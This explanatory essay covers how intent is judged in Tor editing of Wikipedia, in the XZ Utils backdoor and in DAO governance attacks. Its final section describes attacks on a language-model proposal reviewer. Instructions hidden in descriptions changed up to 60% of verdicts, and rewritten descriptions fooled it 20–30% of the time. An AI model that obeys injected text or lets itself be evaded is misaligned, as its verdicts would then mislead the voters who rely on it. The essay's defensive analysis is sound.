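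Tor is a network that hides a user's internet (IP) address by passing traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers. Wikipedia blocks it because vandals could use it to get around bans, but the block had gaps. Tran and colleagues used public lists of Tor's exit points to find 11,363 edits that Tor users made to English Wikipedia between 2007 and March 2018. For comparison, they took three random samples of the same size from the same months: edits by people who were not logged in, first edits by new accounts, and edits by registered users with some experience.

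Tran and colleagues set ORES to treat every edit as coming from an account created that second, so that the editors' status would not affect the scores. They estimated a 72.5% chance that a Tor edit was in good faith, compared with a baseline of 70.5% for newcomers' first edits and 82.8% for edits by experienced registered editors. The two-point gap between Tor users and newcomers was statistically significant, but they thought it unlikely to matter in practice.

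These percentages are model scores, and the study's other measures help to show how far to trust them.

| Measure | Tor | Not logged in | First edit | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith, ORES estimate | 72.5% | about 71% | 70.5% | 82.8% |
| Not damaging, ORES estimate | 60.1% | 58.4% | 56.7% | 72.1% |
| Not damaging, judged by people | 70.1% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 92.7% |
| Reverted (articles, to 2013) | 41.1% | 30.3% | 35.2% | 5.5% |
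| Mean words and markup surviving (to 2013) | 547 | 282 | 456 | 836 |

For the third row, four people read about 3,300 edits without knowing who had made them and judged 92.7% of registered editors' edits harmless. Harmless edits are nearly always well meant, so the true good-faith rate for this group was probably at least that high, about ten percentage points above the ORES estimate. Part of the gap may come from treating experienced editors as brand new. The scores are better for comparing groups than for estimating how many people in a group meant well.

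The last row shows how much of the added text remained seven revisions later, excluding edits that were themselves reverts. Tor users did well on this measure, although a few very large contributions raised their average. They did worst on reverts, apparently because they often undid other people's edits, and other editors let only 29% of those reverts stand. Of their other edits, 63.8% survived, almost the same as the 64.7% for first edits. Some patrollers also objected to Tor itself. When they gave a reason for reverting a Tor edit, they mentioned something like a proxy, a ban or a failure to log in 7.6% of the time.

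The clearest signs of bad intent came from sequences of edits, which a score for a single edit can't capture. Wikipedia forbids more than three reverts by one user on the same page within 24 hours. Tran and colleagues found 30 violations by Tor users and only 13 in the three comparison groups combined, even after searching the two days following each revert in those groups. It was common for a Tor user to repeatedly delete vandalism warnings that administrators had left on the user's own discussion page. Each deletion might look harmless alone, but together they suggest that the user knew the rules and was trying to avoid them.

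ORES would also have been little help to patrollers reviewing Tor edits. At the threshold it recommended for bots, it flagged only 10 edits in a hand-checked sample of 847. All 10 were damaging, but it missed 96% of the damaging edits. At the threshold for human review, it sent 520 of the 847 to patrollers, and 206 of those were damaging. ORES's developers had predicted that patrollers could skip 89% of edits at this threshold, but for Tor edits they could have skipped only 39%. When Tran and colleagues looked at some of the disagreements between ORES and the human readers, the readers had often noticed things that ORES could not detect, such as a link to a spam site or a change that made no sense in its context. A current language model would probably catch many of these.

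The study is evidence that a typical Tor edit was about as good as a typical newcomer's. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if Wikipedia lifted the block, because the people who got through may be unusual. Some probably made one casual correction without knowing about the block. Others may have been banned users with a grudge and the patience to keep trying new connections. Tran and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities but still think the value of letting Tor users contribute may exceed the harm.

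### What happened when patrollers saw a flag

A biased model could still make moderation fairer if patrollers were more biased without it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested this on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. The Recent Changes page flagged edits as "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging" when their ORES damage scores passed fixed thresholds. Edits just above and just below a threshold are almost the same quality, but only those above it get the flag, so if reverts jump at the threshold, the flag is the most likely cause.

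At the lowest threshold, the estimated chance of a revert on English Wikipedia jumped from 5.5–5.8% to 16.8–17.7%, and at the middle threshold it jumped from about 25% to about 47%. Patrollers may have looked at more of the flagged edits, or they may have trusted the flag when they were unsure. The study can't separate these explanations.

| Editor | Flag | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
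|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | Maybe damaging | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | Maybe damaging | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Unregistered | Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | Likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Registered, no user page | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with user page | Maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, patrollers reverted unregistered editors about three times as often as registered ones at the lowest threshold and about twice as often at the middle one. They treated the two groups much more equally when edits were flagged. TeBlunthuis and colleagues see this as evidence that flags can reduce unfair suspicion of unregistered people. That is reasonable, but the gap narrowed because patrollers reverted registered editors more often when their edits were flagged. They also reverted unregistered editors more often with a flag than without one.

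Although the flags narrowed the gap in reverts between registered and unregistered editors, they widened the gap between established users and newcomers, whom the good-faith score was supposed to protect. Most committed editors create a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile, early on, so not having one suggests that an editor is new. At the lowest threshold, a flag more than tripled the reverts of registered editors without a user page but less than doubled those of editors with one. There was no detectable difference at the higher thresholds.

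As a rough test of whether the extra reverts were deserved, TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted how often a third editor undid a revert. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone fell slightly when an edit was flagged, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the middle threshold. They found no effect for editors without user pages. These figures offer some reassurance, but they miss wrongful reverts that nobody else noticed and reversed. The study also covered only the damage flags, so it doesn't show whether patrollers who saw a good-faith prediction were kinder to the person they reverted.

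### From good faith to revert risk

Wikimedia has since moved its models from ORES to a newer system called Lift Wing. Around the time of the move, Finnish Wikipedia's list of recent changes began marking practically every edit "very likely bad faith", according to a report on Wikimedia Phabricator. The old damage and good-faith models also run on Lift Wing, but in *Help migrate WikiLoop*, another Phabricator page, the machine learning team offers the Revert Risk family of models as replacements.

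Revert Risk predicts whether other editors will revert an edit, not whether the edit was made in good faith. Trokhymovych and colleagues built the multilingual version, which processes the changed text with a small language model and combines the result with other information about the edit and the editor. They trained it on past reverts, so they didn't need volunteers to label edits in each language, and a single model covers 47 languages. It was also more accurate than ORES. At a setting that caught 75% of the edits that were later reverted, its precision was 28%, compared with 22% for ORES.

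Revert Risk loses the distinction that the good-faith score was built to make. It treats the editor who got the mayor's name right and the one who typed an insult as the same kind of case, because both would be reverted. Reverts can even make someone who removes vandalism look like a vandal. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that when two people keep undoing each other's edits, half of the reverted edits may be honest attempts to remove vandalism. They removed many of these from the training data because software can't easily tell the two sides apart.

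Revert Risk is less biased than ORES by Trokhymovych and colleagues' measure. It flagged anonymous edits at 9.5 times the rate of registered editors' edits, close to the real revert ratio of 7.9. But the flagging study suggests that this ratio partly reflects patrollers' own suspicion, since they reverted unregistered editors much more often than registered ones with similar scores. A model that matches the ratio may reproduce some of that suspicion. Trokhymovych and colleagues also tried a version that used the text but no information about the editor. It ranked edits as well as ORES overall, and flagged anonymous edits at only 3.1 times the rate of others. They preferred the version with information about editors because it was more accurate.

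According to a project description on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia staff were preparing in late 2025 to add Revert Risk filters to Wikipedias that had no damage or good-faith models, which implies that other editions still had them. According to an engineer's log on the same site, the rollout reached Thai Wikipedia that December, and a version of Revert Risk was scoring English edits in January 2026. Patrollers on some editions can therefore still filter by predicted intent, but the newly added filters predict only whether an edit will be reverted. A proposal on Phabricator would also let Wikipedia's automatic edit filters act on a Revert Risk score before an edit is saved. A false positive could then stop a newcomer's edit before any patroller saw it.

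### What temporary accounts hide

Patrollers also see less about anonymous editors than they did when ORES was new. Wikipedia used to publish the IP address of anyone who edited without logging in. In November 2025, English Wikipedia followed more than a thousand other wikis in replacing the address with an automatically assigned name, such as "~2025-01234-78" (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). Administrators and editors with a special permission can still see the addresses. Privacy rules allow them to use the addresses only to investigate and deal with abuse such as vandalism, harassment and spam (Sifaoui, 2025, *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*).

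The change to temporary accounts removes evidence about who an editor is, because an IP address can point to a town, a school or an employer. Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts lists protection from political persecution as one benefit. The assigned name still shows that the editor hasn't registered, so a patroller who distrusts unregistered editors can still identify them easily.

Patrolling seems to have continued much as before, according to early figures. In *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, staff compared the 30 days before and after the change on English Wikipedia and three other large wikis, and checked the same dates in earlier years. They found no significant change in the number of edits, the share made by people who weren't logged in, or the total number of blocks, though IP addresses made up a smaller share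 of those blocks. Staff did not examine whether patrollers became more or less likely to revert unregistered editors' work.

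## The XZ Utils backdoor and the search for malicious contributors

Open-source software projects publish their code and accept changes from strangers. Other programs may come to rely on a bad change before anyone notices it, which makes it harder to undo than a bad edit to Wikipedia. XZ Utils is an open-source set of free tools for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began helping Lasse Collin, who had maintained XZ Utils since 2009. Less than two and a half years later, as co-maintainer, Jia Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

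### How Jia Tan gained control

The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the story from public emails and code records in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan sent a first patch (a proposed change) to the project's mailing list in October 2021. It added a small settings file, and the patches that followed seem harmless even in retrospect. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin had not accepted one of Jia Tan's patches, although he had accepted four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

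The emails became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of the month, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the email addresses used to complain have not been found anywhere else online, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

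By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add changes without Collin's approval, and in 2023 he took over publishing new versions. In June 2023 someone using the name Hans Jansen sent two patches that made XZ slightly faster and also created the opening that the backdoor later used. Jansen reappeared in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the version with the backdoor.

Jia Tan hid the backdoor in files that looked like test samples for the compression tools. The script that unpacked it was only in the release package, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions download, not in the project's public code repository. Several distributions had modified SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely, in a way that made it load part of XZ. On those systems, an attacker with the right secret key could run commands without logging in.

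Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that SSH logins were using too much processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund alerted Debian on 28 March and the public a day later. By then, the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

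### What a reader could have known

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code), 2,944 events on the code-hosting site GitHub and 307 mailing list messages. Only eight commits contained malicious code, all from 2024, so someone who had read every earlier commit would not have seen any of the backdoor's code. Jia Tan made about 500 commits to XZ, of which fewer than 2% were malicious. Much of the rest was documentation and translation. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently and answered users' questions, more often than Collin did.

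| Period | What was public | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to March 2022 | Small, useful patches from a newcomer | A new volunteer |
| April to June 2022 | Unknown people demanding a new maintainer | Impatient users of a slow project |
| July 2022 to May 2023 | The newcomer taking over releases and contact addresses | A tired maintainer getting help |
| June 2023 to January 2024 | A stranger's patches, and less automatic testing of the feature they added | Faster code that the tests could not handle |
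| February and March 2024 | Unused test files, a release package that differed from the repository, and new errors | Common practice, and a bug |

The 2022 emails were probably the best early clue. A suspicious reader could have checked whether Kumar and Ens had ever contributed anything or existed elsewhere online. But their main complaint was true, since Collin said he had too little time. Collin had also been working with Jia Tan privately, so outside readers couldn't judge the relationship. Even proof that the emails were coordinated wouldn't have shown that a backdoor was coming, since someone might invent supporters just to gain control of a well-known project.

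By 2023, other projects were relying on Collin's trust in Jia Tan. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unusual inputs to find faults, had been testing XZ. In July Jia Tan asked it to stop testing the feature Jansen had added. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that the feature really was incompatible with the tests. OSS-Fuzz's software automatically labelled the request as ready to accept because Jia Tan was a listed maintainer with a record of contributions, and the request went through quickly.

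The first detectable evidence appeared in February 2024, in the files rather than in Jia Tan's messages. Freund noticed that the first version with the backdoor included new test files that no test used. Anyone who compared the release package with the repository could also have found the altered script.

Even after finding the backdoor, Freund had to infer who was responsible. He thought it was more likely to be Jia Tan than someone who had broken into Jia Tan's computer, because Jia Tan had posted on several mailing lists about supposed fixes for the errors the backdoor caused. GitHub suspended both Jia Tan and Collin, the other maintainer, whom Jia Tan had deceived. Collin, whose username is Larhzu, got his account back on 2 April, after about five days.

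### Looking for warning signs in contribution records

In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) tested whether simple rules could pick out Jia Tan from contributors to XZ and 19 comparison projects, all connected to the same part of Linux. Nealon loaded their GitHub and code records into a database and wrote two rules based on published accounts of the attack. The first flagged people who approved their own changes, with no other reviewer, within two years of their first contribution. The second flagged people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while being active for less than 20% of its history. Both rules excluded anyone who had started more than four years earlier.

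The first rule flagged four of the 1,996 people who had submitted changes for review on GitHub, and the second also flagged four. Jia Tan was on both lists. The lists also included five other people, whom Nealon investigated and judged to be innocent.

| Contributor | Time before first self-approved change | Share of commits | Share of project history | What Nealon found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan | 10 months | 17.4% | 12.5% | The attacker |
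| A | 2 months | 6.9% | 4.7% | Became main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person |
| B | 7 months | not flagged | not flagged | Had contributed for years from an address not linked to the current account |
| C | 20 months | not flagged | not flagged | Shared a company email domain with the maintainer |
| D | not flagged | 7.2% | 16.7% | Listed maintainer with a company email address |
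| E | not flagged | 18.4% | 18.3% | Long-term contributor, confirmed on a project website |

Contributor A looked worse than Jia Tan on the first rule, because A started sooner and approved 43 changes alone, compared with Jia Tan's 24. Nealon considers both rules useful signals because they flagged so few people. That seems fair if a flag only leads a project to review itself more closely. But each rule flagged three innocent people in 19 comparison projects. At that rate, each would flag about 1,600 innocent people in 10,000 projects, and very few of those projects are likely to have a malicious contributor like Jia Tan.

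Nealon cleared these people with evidence of their identity, such as a company email address, an in-person meeting or a name on a website. A volunteer who uses a pseudonym for privacy may have none of these and would be much harder to clear. Nealon points out that contributors have legitimate reasons to use aliases and warns investigators not to presume malice.

The first rule could have flagged Jia Tan in December 2022, more than a year before the backdoor. By then Collin had openly made Jia Tan a co-maintainer, so the flag would have given him little new information. The study doesn't show when the second rule would have worked, because Nealon calculated each person's share of the commits from the project's whole history, including the period after the attack.

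*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that Jia Tan's behaviour had changed, using XZ's commits, GitHub issues (public discussions of problems) and emails from 2008 to 2025. Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file edit, compared with 47 for Collin. A network linking authors to the files they edited showed Jia Tan's influence peaking around the time of the attack. Some malicious commits came at unusual hours, but so did some harmless ones.

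Welsh and colleagues also scored the tone and style of Jia Tan's GitHub issues and used a program to sort the issues into groups. Two groups fitted best, which they take as a hint that two people may have shared the account. This is weak evidence, because the sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests. Tone was also one of the features it used, so the groups might only separate friendly messages from irritated ones. The pressure on Collin in 2022 doesn't appear in the GitHub issues because it took place on the mailing list, before the project moved to GitHub. Welsh and colleagues compared Jia Tan mainly with Collin and gave no false-positive rate, so their work can't show how many honest maintainers would look equally strange. They present it as a proposal for future research.

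None of these three studies used a language model to judge intent. Przymus and Durieux labelled activity by hand, with some help from software that classified changed lines. Nealon used database searches, and Welsh and colleagues used older text-analysis tools. Nealon suggests that a language model could find events such as a change of maintainer in a project's discussions. A model could probably also have detected the pressure on Collin, but that pressure would still have had the same ordinary explanations that a human reader would consider. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to help attackers too, by making believable contributions easier to produce. Translations and small documentation fixes, which made up much of Jia Tan's work, are now easy to automate.

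*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among 12 people from six US government agencies. It concludes that there has not yet been significant progress on attributing intent or creating warning signals. The uses of language models discussed included detecting malicious commits, but the report gives no error rates.

### The problem with hindsight

Nealon's rules have a recall of 100%, but only because Nealon wrote them after learning what the one known attacker did. Even testing them on one new attacker would provide little evidence, because a rule that catches only one attacker in 20 would still pass 5% of the time. The number of false positives is also uncertain, because undiscovered attackers are counted as innocent.

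Przymus and Durieux acknowledge the risk of hindsight bias in their work. They say Jia Tan's apparently rapid growth in skill and large investment of time now seem suspicious, but are often impossible to distinguish from the behaviour of a keen and capable newcomer. An exhausted maintainer may be right to let a helper change the code, publish releases and receive bug reports, as Collin did. Przymus and Durieux also say it remains unclear whether Jansen's patches were a genuine improvement or part of the plan.

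Hindsight can also lead people to see clues that aren't there. In an email thread called *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) suspected that unusual time zones on some commits came from trips to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024) replied that Collin had processed many of those commits, which might explain the time zones. Two days later, Colomar reported finding a mistake in the analysis. Another participant, Vegard, attributed the oddities to "normal boring maintainer edits".

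A longer record of commits isn't necessarily a better guide to intent. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes an industry meeting where one participant argued that a single commit reveals little about intent, but that all of a person's commits over time reveal more. That may be true of a careless attacker, but Jia Tan's record would have misled a reader, because each month of useful work made the account look more trustworthy. Others thought that intent could only be inferred from what a commit does, and noted that this makes it hard to tell an attack from an honest mistake. A participant at the government meeting suggested that an attacker could easily exploit this by copying a well-known programming error from a public catalogue and, if caught, calling it an accident.

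People have since applied the warning signs to new cases. In April 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) described suspicious emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. Somebody wanted to become a maintainer of one project to "address any critical vulnerabilities", according to Fortune (2024), and the foundation saw a similar pattern in two others. The warning signs included friendly but persistent pressure from little-known people and requests from newcomers to become maintainers. Refusing such a request is sensible whatever the sender wants. But because the attempt failed, no backdoor exists to confirm the sender's intent, so the case can't confidently be counted as a correct detection.

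An attacker who read Nealon's paper could avoid the first rule by waiting 25 months before approving a change or by having a second fake account approve it. Such evasion would harm software projects less if they used the rule to check their own procedures, because a procedure that lets one person publish unreviewed code is worth fixing even if that person is honest.

### Checking who contributors are

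The campaign against Collin relied on identities that took almost no effort to create. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could require proof of identity from new maintainers, for example through the European Union's system for proving identity online. Debian already requires something similar. Its package maintainers meet new members in person and check their identity documents before vouching for their cryptographic keys. Such checks make fake supporters harder to create and identify someone who could be held legally responsible, which may deter some attackers.

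Identity checks don't reveal what a verified person intends to do. Lins and colleagues warn that attackers could steal an identity, fool the authority that issues it, or bribe or blackmail its owner. They speculate that a well-funded, sophisticated organisation was behind the XZ attack. Such an organisation could probably recruit somebody with genuine documents. Identity checks can also endanger honest people. Somebody who maintains privacy software may face punishment if their government learns their name. A trusted organisation could verify names without publishing them, but its records would then become a target.

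Participants at the government meeting disagreed about whether to check maintainers' identities. Some organisations check the identity of every open-source maintainer, and participants noted that fake accounts are easy to use without safeguards. Others said that identity checks conflict with open-source culture and preferred to judge software by its reputation and the visible record of its development. Jia Tan would have done well if judged by reputation and might have failed an identity check, so the XZ backdoor gives some support to those who want checks. The argument for identity checks is strongest for the few people who can publish a release of widely used software alone, and much weaker for someone correcting a translation.

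### Safeguards that do not depend on intent

A project can instead require a second person to approve every change, including changes by maintainers. This doesn't require suspecting anyone, and an attacker must then deceive or control two people. But reviewers miss things. One of Jia Tan's commits in February 2024 disabled a security feature with a small typing error. The record lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the error. In 2021, reviewers at another project, libarchive, approved a change by Jia Tan that replaced a function with a less safe one, though it is uncertain whether that change was connected to the XZ attack. Small projects may also have no second reviewer, and one official at the government meeting doubted that anyone really reads open-source code.

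Reviewers of the repository would also have missed the script in the release package. With reproducible builds, everyone who builds a program from the same source code gets an identical result, so anyone can check whether the published program matches its source. Reproducible builds alone wouldn't have helped with XZ, because a build that starts from a compromised release package reproduces the backdoor. The package also has to match the repository. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages important to internet servers and found that only 10 used source files generated automatically from the repository. They suggest that distributions take code directly from repositories, or that projects create release packages with automated steps that anyone can inspect. Projects could also generate test files from readable commands, which would leave fewer places to hide code. Some participants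 at the industry meeting saw little value in reproducible builds and preferred verifiable records of how a program was built.

Software can also test code for suspicious behaviour without considering who wrote it. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that runs a new version of a program on many automatically generated inputs for ten minutes. Lily records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and did not occur when the old version received the same input. In a file-transfer program with a real backdoor that opened when a username contained ":)", Lily narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven suspicious ones.

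Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 programs with real or artificial backdoors, repeating each test 20 times. It detected 90% of backdoors in commits and 83% in releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. They note that an earlier method based on contribution records still produces many false alarms. At Lily's rate, a project with XZ's 2,854 commits would get about six false alarms, and somebody could check each one by briefly looking at some code, without accusing anyone. XZ was not among the programs tested, and its backdoor would have been hard to detect. It responded only to someone with the secret key, which random inputs are very unlikely to match, and its author had already arranged for some of the automatic testing to stop.

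Limiting what a backdoor can reach may be more reliable than searching for malicious contributors. In February 2024, before anyone knew of the attack, a developer proposed that the Linux component libsystemd stop loading XZ automatically, to reduce its dependencies. Its maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. According to Cox, this would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. Running a compression library in its own restricted process would also limit the damage, although Lins and colleagues say this currently takes developers a lot of work.

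They also recommend paying maintainers, who would then have more time for review and less need to give security-critical tasks to people they can't fully trust. After the attack, Collin had to check almost three years of Jia Tan's work. Most of it is still in XZ, according to Nealon. The project now has a second maintainer, a long-term contributor to XZ and the Linux distribution Gentoo.

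## Hostile proposals in organisations governed by token votes

Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the power to change XZ Utils, but in some organisations a stranger can buy that kind of power in a day. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) manages a project or a shared fund through a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers. Members vote with tokens that anyone can buy, and in many DAOs software then carries out the proposals that pass. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) estimates that DAOs control more than $30 billion. It describes an attacker who took ten hours to buy tokens in a DAO called Indexed Finance, propose seizing its funds, vote in favour and sell the tokens. Other members narrowly defeated the proposal.

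A proposal consists of a description in ordinary language, which most voters rely on, and code, which the software will run. Nothing guarantees that the two match. A proposer usually needs a minimum number of tokens, and the proposal passes if it wins a majority and reaches a quorum, a minimum number of votes. Many DAOs then wait a day or more before running the code. Few members take part. Across 26 DAOs, Feichtinger and colleagues found that an average of 5% of all tokens were used to vote. Most voters appear only as wallet addresses, so members often have to judge a proposal without knowing who made it.

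### Tornado Cash: a copied description

Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. In May 2023 its DAO approved a proposal that looked like a repeat of one it had accepted before. The stated purpose, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, was to penalise cheating participants. But the proposer had added a self-destruct function. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that after the vote, the proposer used it to delete the approved code, then put new code in its place. On 20 May the new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, while everyone else combined had about 700,000, according to The Defiant's *Hackers Steal $1M From Tornado Cash, Then Propose to Fix Governance Takeover*.

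The attacker took 483,000 TORN, the DAO's voting tokens. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) values the ether received for most of them at $890,000 and the remaining 39,000 TORN at $160,000, or about $1.05 million in all. Fortune (2023) also puts the loss at more than $1 million. Reports differ more on the number of tokens sold, from 379,300 (ForkLog) to about 470,000 (Fortune).

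The attacker then proposed giving control back. Members agreed by 517,000 votes to none, and the change took effect. This might have been remorse, but the attacker still held TORN. The token had lost over 36% of its value and regained over 8% after the offer, according to Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?*

A familiar description is weak evidence of good intent because anyone can copy one. The code is better evidence because it determines what will happen. At another DAO, Pepe Cash, a proposer copied the description of an approved transfer of about 4 trillion tokens to a marketing wallet, but the code sent 12.6 trillion to the proposer. Anyone who compared the description with the code could have seen that the amount and the recipient were wrong.

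Comparing the code with the proposal's description might not have been enough at Tornado Cash, because the harmful code did not exist until after the vote. A reader would have had to notice the self-destruct function and question why a proposal to penalise cheats needed it. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) therefore checks whether anyone could change a proposal's code later before comparing it with the description. Of about 120,000 addresses that proposals relied on, 1,172 had unpublished code, so voters couldn't have made either check. Another 140 had been created with an instruction that can allow the code at an address to be replaced, although the study recorded none that could self-destruct.

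### Compound: agreed facts, disputed intent

Compound is a lending service governed by a DAO whose members vote with a token called COMP. In 2024 a large investor known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys proposed three times that the DAO put COMP into goldCOMP, an investment product they had created. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

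| Proposal | Submitted | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | 6 May | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 279 | 15 July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 289 | 24 July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The third request was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. The group's proposal text, preserved in Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), called this 5% of the treasury's COMP that was not earning interest. The share was apparently larger, because figures in *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, imply that about 10 million COMP existed. The request was therefore about 5% of all COMP, including tokens that the treasury didn't own.

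Until 34 minutes before voting closed, Proposal 289 had only 118,600 votes in favour, almost the same as the failed Proposal 279 and far below the quorum of 400,000. Another 563,591 votes in favour then came in. Pahari and colleagues linked the support to 29 addresses. In late March those addresses held only 853 COMP between them, and they had never voted on Compound proposals. By late July they had gathered about 682,000 COMP, mostly from exchanges but including 118,089 borrowed through Compound.

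Pahari and colleagues' suggestion that opponents had become complacent is only partly right. Opposition grew by about 55,000 votes between the second and third proposals, but the third would have failed if everyone who opposed the first had also voted against it.

The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) gives both sides of the argument that followed over what these facts meant. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had written that the campaign could count as an attack if the group kept trying to take funds against the clear wishes of all the other delegates. Wintermute, another participant, objected that the DAO could not recall its money on its own. It could vote to permit a withdrawal, but the Golden Boys' shared wallet would then have to carry it out. According to alextnetto.eth and colleagues, the group could also direct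 the votes attached to the invested tokens, which would raise its share from 6% of all COMP to 11%. Humpy had already used several wallets to control more than half the vote at another DAO, Balancer, in 2022.

Humpy replied that "steal funds" was misleading. The money would go into a contract that allowed only a few actions, and the group had added these limits in response to earlier criticism. Supporters could also point out that they had won under Compound's own rules, and that people holding so much COMP would lose money if Compound failed. Ogle, one of the people named as controlling the shared wallet, had not known about the vote but described the group as "self-serving but good actors" and doubted that it meant harm. Bryan Colligan, who led Compound's growth team, thought the goldCOMP plan was a poor investment anyway, because it offered about 10% while most of the alternatives offered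 returns starting at 15% to 20%.

The late votes and scattered addresses are good evidence that the group planned to win by surprise. They are weaker evidence that it planned to keep the money, because people who sincerely believed in an unpopular investment would also have had reason to hide their voting power. Wintermute's objection is more useful because it depends on what the contract allowed, not on what Humpy intended.

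Colligan offered a product that would pay a share of Compound's profits to people who locked up their COMP, if Humpy cancelled Proposal 289. The Defiant reported that Compound's team would otherwise go ahead with a rival proposal to remove the group's voting power. Humpy accepted and both proposals were dropped, so nobody found out what the group would have done with the money. In August members voted 1,398,783 to none to give a guardian the power to cancel proposals.

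### Language models as proposal reviewers

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, built a system that compares a proposal's description with its code before the proposal takes effect. It first simulates the vote and runs the code on a copy of the blockchain, producing a list of actions such as "transfer 90 ether to this address". A language model then has to quote the words in the description that justify each action. For risky actions, such as moving money or changing who controls a contract, the quotation has to include an address, an amount or a named operation, so a vague phrase like "responsibilities may be adjusted" isn't enough.

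Cai and colleagues tested the method on 3,864 past proposals. Two experts had judged that 893 of these contained an action the description didn't cover. Recall was 98.3% and precision 81.7%. Without the stricter rule for risky actions, recall fell to 82.4%. Most false alarms involved vague but apparently harmless descriptions, which they think a person should check anyway.

They also compared this method, which requires a quotation for each action, with a direct question, using eight models and 144 proposals. The direct question was whether a proposal contained malicious or hidden behaviour that the description left out. The models caught between 35% and 79% of the mismatches with the direct question, and 83% to 99% when they had to find quotations. Claude Fable 5 improved most, from 35.1% to 85.7%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a model could lose marks for reasonably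 declining to call a careless omission malicious. Still, asking where the description mentions a transfer gives the model something to check, so it has less need to guess about malice.

A mismatch usually didn't mean that the proposer was hostile. In a scan of 10,190 proposals, the system flagged 671. Cai and colleagues judged 69 of these malicious and 475 careless, and couldn't settle the other 127. The system's precision as a detector of malice was therefore about 10%, or 29% if every unsettled case was malicious. These counts are uncertain, because Cai and colleagues write in an appendix that the 69 and 475 came from the 893 labelled mismatches instead.

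The label "malicious" was mostly the opinion of Cai and colleagues, as projects had confirmed only nine of the 69 cases. Their rule required a risky hidden action and a description that actively misled voters. Yet one of the nine confirmed cases was a transfer of 90 ether described only by the letter "a", which concealed the transfer but hardly misled anyone about it.

The system has other weaknesses:

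- **Rewritten descriptions.** Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 84 malicious descriptions to fool the system, which also ran on GPT-4o. About 20% of attempts succeeded when the attacker knew the general method, and 30% when it knew the exact instructions. A stronger attacker might do better.
- **Hidden instructions.** Commands to the model, placed inside a description, changed up to 60% of verdicts. This fell to 4% after the researchers marked the description as untrusted text.
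- **Later changes.** The simulation uses the blockchain as it stood just after submission. For a proposal like the one at Tornado Cash, it would probably run the harmless version.
- **Open disputes.** Proposal 289's description listed the transfer of 499,000 COMP and the permission to invest it, and its code contained the same two actions. A correct comparison should therefore pass it.

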